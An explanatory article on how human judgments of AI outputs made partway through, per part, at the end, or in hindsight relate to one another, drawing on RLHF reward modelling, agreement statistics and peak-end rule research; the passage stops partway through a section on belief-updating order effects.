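# Do human judgments of partial AI outputs agree with judgments of finished ones?

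## The judgments being compared, and what agreement means

Developers use human judgments of AI outputs to compare systems and to train them. People score chatbot answers, pick the better of two summaries, or mark the errors in a chain of reasoning. A person can judge an output part by part as it unfolds, or judge it once when it is finished. The two kinds of judgment do not always match, and when they differ, a developer has to choose which to train the system on.

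Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and it gives a five-paragraph answer. In the first two paragraphs, the chatbot misreads the question and assumes the tenant left before the lease ended. It corrects the mistake in the third, then sets out the right steps and drafts a letter in the last two. A rater reads one paragraph at a time and, after each of the first four, scores the answer so far out of 10, giving 3, 2, 5 and 7. After the fifth, the rater gives the whole answer a 7. The four earlier scores average 4.25, but the rater has made no mistake, because the answer deserved a 2 when it was only two paragraphs of misdirected advice and can deserve a 7 now that it has ended up useful.

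### Four kinds of judgment

The scores of 3, 2, 5 and 7 are running judgments, which are ratings of an output so far, made before the rater has seen the rest. Each one covers the whole prefix, meaning everything in the output up to that point, so the 5 after paragraph three is a score for all three paragraphs, two of them bad. The closing 7 is a whole-output judgment, which is a single rating of a finished output, or a preference for it over another, given after it ends.

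Suppose the rater then goes back and scores each paragraph separately. Paragraph three might get an 8 because it rescued the answer, and paragraph two might get a 4 because its list of documents proved useful for the letter. These are part judgments, ratings of one sentence, step, turn or clip made with some or all of the rest in view. The running 5 and the part 8 belong to the same place in the text, but when giving the 8, the rater is scoring one paragraph instead of three and knows how the answer turned out.

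Some weeks later the tenant sends the letter and finds that a deadline for claims, which the answer never mentioned, has passed. A score given at that point is a hindsight judgment, meaning one made once the consequences of using the output are known.

| Judgment | What the rater scores | What the rater knows | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | The prefix | The text so far | 3, 2, 5, 7 |
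| Part | One paragraph | That paragraph and the rest of the answer | 3, 4, 8, 8, 7 |
| Whole-output | The finished answer | The full answer | 7 |
| Hindsight | The finished answer | The full answer and what came of using it | 3 |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formally describes every judgment as depending on a "feedback state", which includes what the person knows, how tired they are, what the interface shows and records, and the state of the model. Two raters with identical standards can therefore give different scores to the same text.

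Whole-output judgments and hindsight judgments can differ a lot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recruited 200 people to shop in a simulated marketplace with a chatbot's help. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Shoppers decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The mean rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for a chatbot trained on judgments given right after the conversation, but was nearly unchanged, at 3.69 and then 3.71, for one trained on judgments given after a simulated outcome. The size of the gap therefore depends on the system as well as on the judges.

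Running judgments are the scarcest of the four in annotation research. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* that early attempts to collect one score per document in machine translation produced low agreement between raters, and the field settled on scoring each segment with the document on display. That design yields part judgments, but it cannot show what a reader thought before knowing the ending.

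Researchers also choose what counts as the whole output. A score for one chatbot reply is a judgment of the whole reply but only part of the conversation.

### How judgments become reward

Reinforcement learning lets a system act, then adjusts it toward whatever earned a higher score, called the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to the tenant, so developers learn the reward from people's judgments, which are either ratings ("7 out of 10") or pairwise preferences ("this answer is better than that one"). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, though each one carries little information.

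Developers then fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a probability of about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives it about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probability unchanged. Fitting adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts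 the chatbot toward the answers that score well. In the standard arrangement, the network computes one number for the tenant's answer at the last token, and no label shows which paragraphs contributed to it.

Parts can enter in several places. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long instead of whole performances. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The model was Bradley-Terry with the reward of each clip computed as a sum over its moments:

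P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(Σ r₁) / (exp(Σ r₁) + exp(Σ r₂))

They also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people slip even when one clip is plainly better.

That sum is an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many ratings of parts into one score. A bad moment lowers the score by the same amount whether it comes at the start or the end. Christiano and colleagues note that leaving out any discount for time could amount to assuming that the rater is indifferent to when things happen within the clip. This assumption about how people judge hardly matters over two seconds, but it is substantial for a five-paragraph answer that recovers from a bad start.

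Kaufmann and colleagues sort feedback by whether it covers a whole episode, a segment or a single step. Large units give the rater context but make it hard to work out which part earned the score, a problem called credit assignment. Small units remove most of that problem, but people often find them tedious to label. In language models, the units are sentences, conversational turns or reasoning steps. An outcome reward model scores only the finished output, while a process reward model scores its steps. A "good" step may be one that is itself valid (step correctness) or one from which the output is likely to end well (prefix value). Reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve of the reward over time, is the closest thing to a running judgment in their survey.

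### What agreement can mean

Two sets of judgments may agree on the scores, on the order of the outputs, or on the order of the systems that produced them. Suppose a rater's average running judgment is always exactly two points below their judgment of the whole output. The two sets of judgments would then rank the answers identically even though the scores never match. The offset is harmless for a reward model fitted to comparisons, because only the differences between scores matter. It would matter a lot to a developer who discards every answer scoring below 6.

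Correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the outputs, ignoring whether one set is higher overall. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when plotting one set of scores against the other gives a rising straight line. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

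Kim and colleagues' data show how far the senses of agreement can come apart. Ten professional translators scored segments of English-to-Korean translations, sometimes with the segment alone on the screen and sometimes with the full document around it. The mean scores were almost equal, 85.56 and 86.11 out of 100, and the systems came out in much the same order. But scores for isolated segments predicted only 20% of the variance in the scores given in context, which for a single predictor means a correlation of about 0.45. Anyone who looked at the means or the league table would have concluded that context made no difference. (The document score in this protocol is an average of segment scores, so the comparison is between fragments seen alone and parts seen in context. It includes no whole-output judgment.)

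Systems are easier to rank than single answers because their scores are averaged over many outputs. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared automatic scores for long research reports with experts' rankings of the same reports. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 for systems and was 0.25 for individual reports. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) correlates two automatic judges' error marks token by token, their error counts per output, and their average counts per system. System-level agreement may be enough for choosing a product, but training on preferences needs agreement about individual outputs, since each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

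Where judgments are categories such as "good step" and "bad step", raw percentages overstate agreement, because two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of traces. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance, 0.85 − 0.52 = 0.33, by the maximum possible, 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, which gives 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

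Correcting for chance lowers the agreement figure more for preferences between AI outputs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, but chance gives about 50% on a two-way choice, and kappa was between 0.41 and 0.43.

### The reliability ceiling

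Suppose running judgments correlate with whole-output judgments at 0.5. Before treating that as a real difference between the two, one has to know how repeatable each of them is. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs and not noise. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the relation, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

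observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the two sets of judgments have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be near 0.65, the square root of 0.6 × 0.7, even if the underlying judgments agree perfectly (a true correlation of 1). An observed correlation of 0.5 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.77.

Reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 are high for a single rater. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated chatbot answers to 100 prompts, some as text and some as speech. One rater's scores had a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech, while averages over about nine raters reached 0.74 and 0.81. This is what the standard formula for averaging predicts. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),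 which gives 0.74 for nine raters at 0.24. If a study compared one person's running judgments with nine people's averaged judgments of the whole output, and the reliabilities were like these for text, the expected correlation would be at most √(0.24 × 0.74), or 0.42.

The ceiling can be checked against real ratings when enough people have scored the same material. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses ratings of second-language speech from 80 trained raters. For fluency, the reliability of one rater was 0.37, while the reliability of the average of all 80 was about 0.98, so the average was nearly free of noise. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the group average, and the observed correlation was 0.62.

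Reliability also depends on the outputs. When they are all about equally good, raters have little real difference to detect. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a test in which researchers randomly split the fifteen listeners for each pair of synthetic speech clips into halves and compared the halves' majority verdicts. The two majorities agreed 53% of the time on clips from four modern commercial systems, barely better than chance, and 81% of the time on older material full of audible faults. As systems improve, the highest agreement that can be measured between different kinds of judgment can therefore fall.

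Reporting only the correlation corrected for noise can mislead, because the result depends heavily on which reliability goes into the formula. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings made from still and moving images, found an observed correlation of 0.70. Correcting this with one published reliability gives 0.96, and using another gives 0.83. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, where the true correlation was 0.80, corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

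The formula also requires that the errors in the two measures be independent. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) show in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* that independent errors always shrink a correlation, whereas errors common to both measures add correlation. This matters whenever one person supplies both ratings. If the tenant's rater misreads a sentence or is in a generous mood, the error affects both the running judgments and the whole-output judgment, making them look more consistent than they are.

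Noise probably does not explain why Kim and colleagues found that isolated scores predicted only 20% of the variance in scores given in context for coherent documents. For documents they stitched together from different systems' translations, the figure was 52%. Yet document-level agreement among raters was highest for the coherent documents. Reading a coherent document seems to have changed the scores in some consistent way.

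### Why the judgments might diverge

Noise would make any two sets of ratings differ, even two sets of the same kind. Several other mechanisms could make running, part and whole-output judgments differ even if the raters were perfectly reliable.

The most obvious reason the two judgments diverge is new information. The rater in the tenant example could not know at paragraph two that a correction was coming, so it was reasonable to revise the score when it came. This kind of divergence is not evidence against either judgment, and it should shrink once the rater can see the whole text.

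A rater who can see every paragraph may still weight them unequally, for instance by rating the whole output poorly because of one false statement or by giving extra weight to the ending. The peak-end rule proposes one such weighting, in which a retrospective rating follows the most intense moment and the last one. Any of these patterns would make the plain mean of the part judgments differ from the whole-output judgment.

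Memory produces similar effects for a different reason. A rater who judges a long conversation or video at its end relies on what they remember, and they have had less time to forget the later parts. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters scored the second of two chatbot answers somewhat higher than the first, in both text and speech. Rereading should reduce an effect of memory but not an effect of weighting.

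The rater may also be answering a different question. Someone whose opinion has not changed can give different answers to "How is this going?", "Is this paragraph any good?" and "Did this answer help?" A form that asks only about parts also leaves out some qualities of the whole. When Kim and colleagues asked raters which of two passages read as the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent one over the stitched one in 87.3% of trials, but the segment-by-segment scores for coherent and stitched documents were statistically equivalent.

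Finally, asking for ratings partway through may change the final rating. A reader who stops to score every paragraph may read more critically, or may be reluctant to raise a low early score. Detecting this effect requires a comparison group that reads the whole output without interruption and rates it only at the end.

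## Experienced utility and remembered utility

The best-known evidence that moment-by-moment ratings and final ratings can differ comes from psychology. Researchers asked people to rate films, cold water and medical procedures as they experienced them and to give one overall rating afterwards, then looked for a rule connecting the two.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use "decision utility" for the weight an outcome carries in a decision and "experienced utility" for how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, which is how the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility". People can report a feeling as they have it or later from memory, and the later report measures remembered utility. Psychologists now commonly reserve "experienced utility" for what a person feels moment by moment during an episode, and contrast it with remembered utility.

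If every moment has a utility, an episode ought to have a total utility. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, explain the case for adding up the moments using the example of a patient who has a painful injection every day. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth accepts that suffering adds up. For a continuous episode, the total is the area under the curve of feeling against time. Extra pain at the end can then only make the episode worse, and extra pleasure can only make it better, a principle they call temporal monotonicity.

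Remembered utility could differ from such a total because people average the moments instead of adding them, which removes the effect of the episode's length, or because they give some moments more weight than others. Duration neglect is the finding that length has little effect on a retrospective rating. Under the peak-end rule, the weight goes to the most intense moment and the last one. Textbooks tend to present the two together, but an experiment can support duration neglect without showing how much weight the peak and the end carry.

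### Rating an episode while it lasts

Fredrickson and Kahneman gave each viewer a sliding knob that controlled a row of 15 lights above the screen. The yellow light in the middle meant neutral, the seven green lights on one side showed degrees of positive feeling, and the seven red lights on the other showed degrees of negative feeling. Viewers moved the knob whenever their feelings changed, and a computer recorded its mean position every second. After each clip, they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

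Knob ratings resemble running judgments in that viewers gave them without knowing what would come next. But a running judgment covers everything so far, while the knob was meant to show only how the viewer felt at that moment. Viewers seem to have used it as intended, because an earlier peak improved the prediction of the overall rating beyond what the knob's final position gave. If they had used the knob for a cumulative judgment, the final position alone would have predicted the overall rating just as well.

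### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

In the film study, 32 students watched twelve test clips. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were aversive, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a long version of about one to two minutes and a short version made from roughly the first third of the long one. Every student saw the long version of half the clips and the short version of the other half. Fredrickson and Kahneman chose clips that had no plot and showed the same kind of image throughout, so that lengthening a clip would not change what it was about.

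The pleasant clips received an average overall rating of 49.7 out of 100 in their short versions and 52.9 in versions three times as long, a difference that chance could explain. Viewers rated the long puppy film slightly below the short one, although their feelings had stayed positive until almost the end. Discomfort ratings for the aversive clips rose with length, from 55.2 to 65.3, but viewers' moment-by-moment feelings had also worsened as those clips went on. After controlling for peak and end feelings, length had almost no correlation with overall rating for either kind of clip (0.06 and −0.02). Viewers had noticed the difference in length: on average, they estimated that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

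Peak and end feelings together predicted the overall ratings well, with an average correlation of 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for aversive ones. For the aversive clips, the peak alone did better, at 0.76. Fredrickson and Kahneman also computed the mean feeling over each clip, but they set it aside because it offered no new information and the peak and end were more efficient. This left open whether the mean would have predicted the ratings just as well.

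In a second study, 96 other students gave no ratings during the clips and ranked them at the end of the session. Half knew about the ranking task beforehand. For the aversive clips, the average correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 for the students who knew and even lower, 0.12, for those who did not and so had to rely on memory.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested the idea by offering 32 men a choice between two unpleasant trials they had already been through. In the short trial, each man held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order from man to man and gave no hint that the trials would differ in anything but the hand used.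 The men expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of them (69%) chose the long one, though the short one would have meant less pain.

The choice depended on whether the extra half minute felt milder. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 15-point scale, 17 chose the long trial, while only five of the other 11 did. A replication without moment-by-moment ratings gave a similar result, with 24 of 37 choosing the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have asked for another half minute in the water.

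The cold-water result is evidence against the idea that people add up discomfort over time, but it does not show that they average the peak and the end, because a plain average can produce the same preference. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman (1992), which Kahneman and colleagues recount, participants saw discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant episode. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8, although it only adds five minutes of discomfort. Adding cannot explain this judgment, since the longer series has the higher sum (19 against 15), but either average can, since the longer series has a lower mean (4.75 against 5) and a lower average of peak and end (6 against 8). Across all the series in that experiment, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgments, and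 duration added 3%.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) applied the method to 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients reported their pain every minute and afterwards judged the total pain. Their judgments correlated strongly with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. Colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

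Correlations like these cannot show that the ending of an experience affects how people remember it. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This caused little pain. Staff opened the envelope containing each patient's assignment only in the final stage, so the assignment could not affect how they handled the earlier stages.

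Pain over the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the modified ending and 2.5 without it. Patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 and 4.9, respectively, on a 10-centimetre line. Average pain over the whole procedure differed by only 0.2 points, so weighting every minute equally would not easily explain the half-point gap in remembered discomfort. This is better evidence than the cold-water experiment that endings can carry extra weight, though the effect is small. The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over about five years, 53% of the modified group and 48% of the other group returned for another colonoscopy. That difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

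### The peak-end formula

In its simplest form, the rule gives the peak and the end equal weight and everything else none:

peak-end score = (most intense rating + last rating) / 2

Suppose two AI outputs each have five parts, and a rater scores every part out of 10. Output A gets 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and output B gets 3, 3, 9, 3, 7.

| Aggregation rule | Output A | Output B | Better output |
|---|---|---|---|
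| Sum | 30 | 25 | A |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | A |
| Minimum | 6 | 3 | A |
| Peak-end average | 6 | 8 | B |

A scores one point higher than B on the mean but two points lower on the peak-end average. If people judge whole outputs by the peak-end rule, a developer who averages part scores would pick the output people like less.

B's two opening parts don't affect its peak-end score. If the developer cut them, the score would still be 8, while the mean would rise from 5 to 6.3. If B instead gained a sixth part rated 5, the sum would rise to 30 and the mean would stay at 5, but the peak-end score would drop to 7 because the output would end on a lower-rated part.

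One choice the formula leaves to the researcher is how long the end lasts. Fredrickson and Kahneman used the final ten seconds, while Redelmeier and colleagues used the final three minutes. For a written answer, the end could be the last sentence or the last paragraph.

The other choice is what counts as the peak. Pain is rated from zero upward, so its peak is the highest rating. An answer can have both a best moment and a worst one, and either might be more intense. If the 3s in B bother the rater more than the 9 pleases them, the peak is 3, B's score is (3 + 7) / 2 = 5, and A's is higher. The rule therefore makes no firm prediction for mixed material until someone specifies which extreme counts.

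### Peak and end against the plain average

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) meta-analysed 174 effect sizes. They found a correlation of 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) between the peak-end measure and retrospective ratings, and essentially no effect of duration. Peak and end predicted ratings better than the first episode, the least intense episode, the trend over time or the variability did, and about as well as the plain average.

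That last result changes what the 0.581 means. Good prediction by peak and end does not show that people ignore the rest of an episode, because the peak, the end and the mean tend to rise and fall together. Imagine a rater who gives each of five parts exactly equal weight. If the part scores vary equally and correlate with each other at 0.5 across outputs, the correlation between the last part and the overall rating is

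√((1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5) = 0.77

A researcher who looked only at endings would find a strong "end effect" even in someone who weights all five parts equally. The correlation with the overall judgment would be 0.77 for the ending and for every other part. If the parts were unrelated, it would still be 0.45.

Scores for different parts correlate because some people react more strongly than others throughout, and because feelings carry over from one moment to the next. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) cites a mathematical analysis by Cojuharenco and Ryvkin in which the peak-end rule and simple averaging coincide under these conditions.

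Separating the explanations requires a model that includes the mean:

overall rating = a + b₁ × mean + b₂ × peak + b₃ × end

The mean already includes the peak and the end at their ordinary weight, so b₂ and b₃ should be near zero if people only average, and positive if they give peaks and endings extra weight. Material like A and B, where the rules give opposite answers, would also distinguish between the rules.

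Few of the classic studies report all the figures needed, but two large ones give both the plain average and the alternatives to it. One is the randomised colonoscopy trial. The other is *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), in which 401 students added pairs of numbers under time pressure for five to nine blocks of a little over a minute each. After each block, students rated their current effort and discomfort from 1 to 7, and a few minutes after the task they rated the total of each. The hardest block always came somewhere in the middle, which helped to separate the peak from the end.

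| Correlation with the retrospective rating | Plain average | Peak | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant film clips | not reported | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Aversive film clips | not reported | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Colonoscopy pain | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Discomfort during mental arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Effort during mental arithmetic | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.03 |

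The plain average is the best predictor of memory wherever there is a figure for it. In the colonoscopy trial, pain at the start predicted memory about as well as pain at the end (0.32 against 0.33). Figures in different rows are not comparable, because the film correlations are calculated across clips within one person and the others are calculated across people. Comparing people tends to raise every figure, because someone who gives high numbers throughout will also give a high number at the end.

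Hsu and colleagues interpret their results as support for the peak-end rule, because the average added little to what the peak and end already predicted. But when predictors overlap this much, a regression credits their shared predictive power to those entered first, so we would also expect this result if people relied mostly on the average.

Lim and colleagues studied very short episodes. Sixty-six men rated pictures of women one at a time for attractiveness, and on a later day rated their overall satisfaction with sequences of four or seven of those pictures. Averaging again predicted the sequence ratings better than the peak-end rule did, though peak and end each still helped predict them. For long sequences, a model based on only a window of recent pictures did better than one based on all of them, which suggests that limited memory can cause people to give endings more weight.

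None of this undermines duration neglect, because neither a plain average nor the peak-end average depends on an episode's length. The evidence for extra weight on peaks and endings is weaker and varies with the kind of episode.

### Where the rule weakens

The founding experiments used short, fairly uniform and mostly unpleasant episodes. Over longer and more varied stretches of life, the average of people's feelings predicts their remembered ratings better than the peak and end do. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Miron-Shatz (2009) asked people in three national samples to reconstruct a whole day. The average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted how they rated the day. How the day ended had little effect, and peaks mattered mainly when people made comparisons.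 For holidays of 2 to 16 days, Kemp and colleagues found that an average over 24-hour periods best predicted recalled happiness. A study of meals found clear duration neglect but hardly any effect of peak or end, which is further reason to treat duration neglect and the peak-end effect as separate findings.

The variety of an experience may matter as well as its length. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film, about 14 minutes long, in which two scientists cheerfully bring an android to life before one of them kills the other. Students retold the film, and the researchers used their accounts to divide it into episodes and obtain ratings for each. The average ratings across episodes predicted remembered feelings better than the peak and end ratings did.

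The students' scores also show that predicting who liked the film more is different from predicting how high the ratings will be. Right after watching, students rated the film at about 5.9 overall, which was above the 4.9 average of their episode ratings and closer to their peak-end average of 5.5. The film ends with the viewer's own character being deleted, and the last episode was rated only about 3.8, but this did not pull the overall rating down. The study covered 40 people and one film, so it is weak evidence about films in general.

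Tully and Meyvis argued in 2016 that retrospective evaluations do not inherently give endings too much weight. An ending may need to be meaningful to count for more. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe a 1991 study in which pairs of strangers talked for several hours. For those who believed they would not continue on another day, views of the relationship closely followed how they had felt in the last conversation. There was no such link among those who expected to continue, although the last conversation was just as recent.

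Strijbosch and colleagues describe a study of students' holidays in which peaks and ends predicted the remembered experience the next day and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. Li and colleagues explain that people rely more on general knowledge about an event, and less on its details, when they evaluate it later.

Question wording matters even when people look back on the same period. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) combined four samples in which 1,889 people reported their well-being in daily life a total of 131,575 times. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced retrospective judgments, but the size of that influence depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined the peak and the end as a moment, a day or a week. The samples are far larger than those of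 the founding experiments, and they show that the peak-end rule also holds outside the laboratory.

Duration neglect has limits. Li and colleagues cite work showing that length does affect people's judgments when something draws attention to it. Kahneman and colleagues anticipated from the start that length could matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect.

Newer studies of digital products appear to support the peak-end rule but use weaker methods. In Xie and Li (2026), *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, 32 students learned four or eight words in a vocabulary app. Their overall rating correlated at 0.76 with the average of peak and end but at only 0.31 with the mean of their page ratings, a far bigger gap than in the older studies. However, the students rated the pages while watching a replay after the task, so they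 already knew how the session had gone when they judged its parts. In a second experiment with 56 other students, brighter colours and cartoon-like graphics on the completion page or the final check-in page raised the overall rating. No group saw these changes on an earlier page, where they might have raised the rating just as much.

Li and colleagues surveyed 324 outpatients a few minutes after a consultation. Patients' trust in the doctor correlated at 0.86 with their rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their rating of the process and 0.83 with their rating of its high point. These correlations are too close to justify preferring one part over another. Patients also gave all their ratings after the visit, in one questionnaire, so a general impression could have influenced every answer. Li and colleagues describe the peak-end rule and an averaging rule as rivals, with the peak-end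 rule performing relatively better as episodes become more intense and more clearly divided into segments. That fits most of the evidence, though no single study has varied intensity and segmentation together.

### Applying the rule to written answers

Someone rating a chatbot's answer can reread it before giving a score. Lim and colleagues cite two studies in which people did not follow the peak-end rule when the task was easy, with no distraction and little to remember. A rater with five paragraphs in view is close to that position, unlike one who has scrolled through a long research report or does not look back. Even rereading may not remove the pattern entirely, since Varey and Kahneman's participants showed it while working from a series of numbers rather than memories of their own pain.

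Reading is rarely intense, and most answers have no moment that stands out like the last seconds of an amputation film. For an even answer like A, the mean and the peak-end average are equal. The choice of rule matters when part of an answer does stand out. The part that stands out is likely to be a mistake, such as an invented quotation or a dangerous dose, so the relevant extreme is probably the worst part rather than the best.

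Duration neglect is the least safe of these findings to apply to AI outputs, because readers can see how long an answer is, especially when they compare two side by side. Temporal monotonicity also applies less well. More pleasure is better than less, but another acceptable paragraph can make an answer worse by wasting the reader's time. A reader who marks down a padded answer is therefore not making the mistake that participants made in the cold-water experiment.

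The limit on delay matters less, because annotators usually score an answer within minutes, when peaks and endings still predict well. It could matter for hindsight judgments, which may come weeks later. Developers directly control the wording of the question. Scharbert and colleagues' results suggest that annotators may weight the parts differently when asked "How good was this answer overall?" than when asked a more specific question.

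Perhaps the biggest difference is that Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose clips without a plot. Nothing late in the penguin film changes the value of what came before. In the tenant's answer, the correction in paragraph three changes the value of paragraph two, and a conclusion can show that an earlier argument was empty. Kahneman and colleagues noted one such case, in which people may not count the pleasure of hoping for a good outcome once the episode has ended in disappointment. The plain average and the peak-end average both treat the ratings of the moments as fixed and differ only in how they weight them. If reading the end changes what a reader thinks of the beginning, no set of weights applied to the original ratings will fully recover the final judgment.

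## How the timing of the question changes the answer

Two raters can read the same text in the same order and give different final scores because one of them also had to give a score after every paragraph. Psychologists have studied this effect in people who revise a belief as evidence arrives and in people who rate an experience while it lasts. The two groups of studies seem to show opposite effects, probably because the researchers asked people different questions along the way.

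### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out the best-known account of belief revision in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). Their model compares people who state their belief after each piece of evidence with people who state it once, after all the evidence. In the first case, each new item adjusts the previous answer:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the strength of belief after item k, from 0 to 1, and S_(k−1) is the belief just before it, which serves as an anchor. The term s(x_k) is the person's evaluation of the new item, R is the reference point they compare it with, and w_k is the weight they give it. When people treat items as evidence for or against a claim, s(x_k) runs from −1 to 1 and R is zero. The weight then depends on the current belief:

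w_k = α × S_(k−1) for evidence against the claim

w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)) for evidence in favour

Here α and β are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The more strongly someone believes a claim, the more a negative item lowers the belief and the less a positive item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

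Suppose a rater is judging whether a chatbot's research report is reliable. The rater starts at 0.5 and checks two citations, of which one is accurate (+0.6) and the other is invented (−0.6). With α and β both equal to 1, the order of checking changes the result:

| Order of checking | Start | After first citation | After second citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, then invented | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
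| Invented, then accurate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The later citation counts for more, which is a recency effect. The gap of 0.36 is the product of the two items' strengths, 0.6 × 0.6, and is the same for any starting belief. The model therefore predicts more recency when good and bad items are further apart, and no order effect when all the items point the same way. For example, two accurate citations with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 bring the rater's belief to 0.86 in either order.

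A person who answers only at the end combines the evidence first and adjusts once:

S_k = S_0 + w_k × [s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

If the rater gives both citations equal weight, they cancel out and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. If the first citation gets 60% of the weight, the belief ends at 0.56 when the accurate one comes first and 0.44 when the invented one does. This is a primacy effect, in which early items count for more. Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for mixed evidence depend on how many items there are and how hard they are to process:

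| Evidence | Belief stated after each item | Belief stated once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series of simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series of complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series (about 17 items or more) | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

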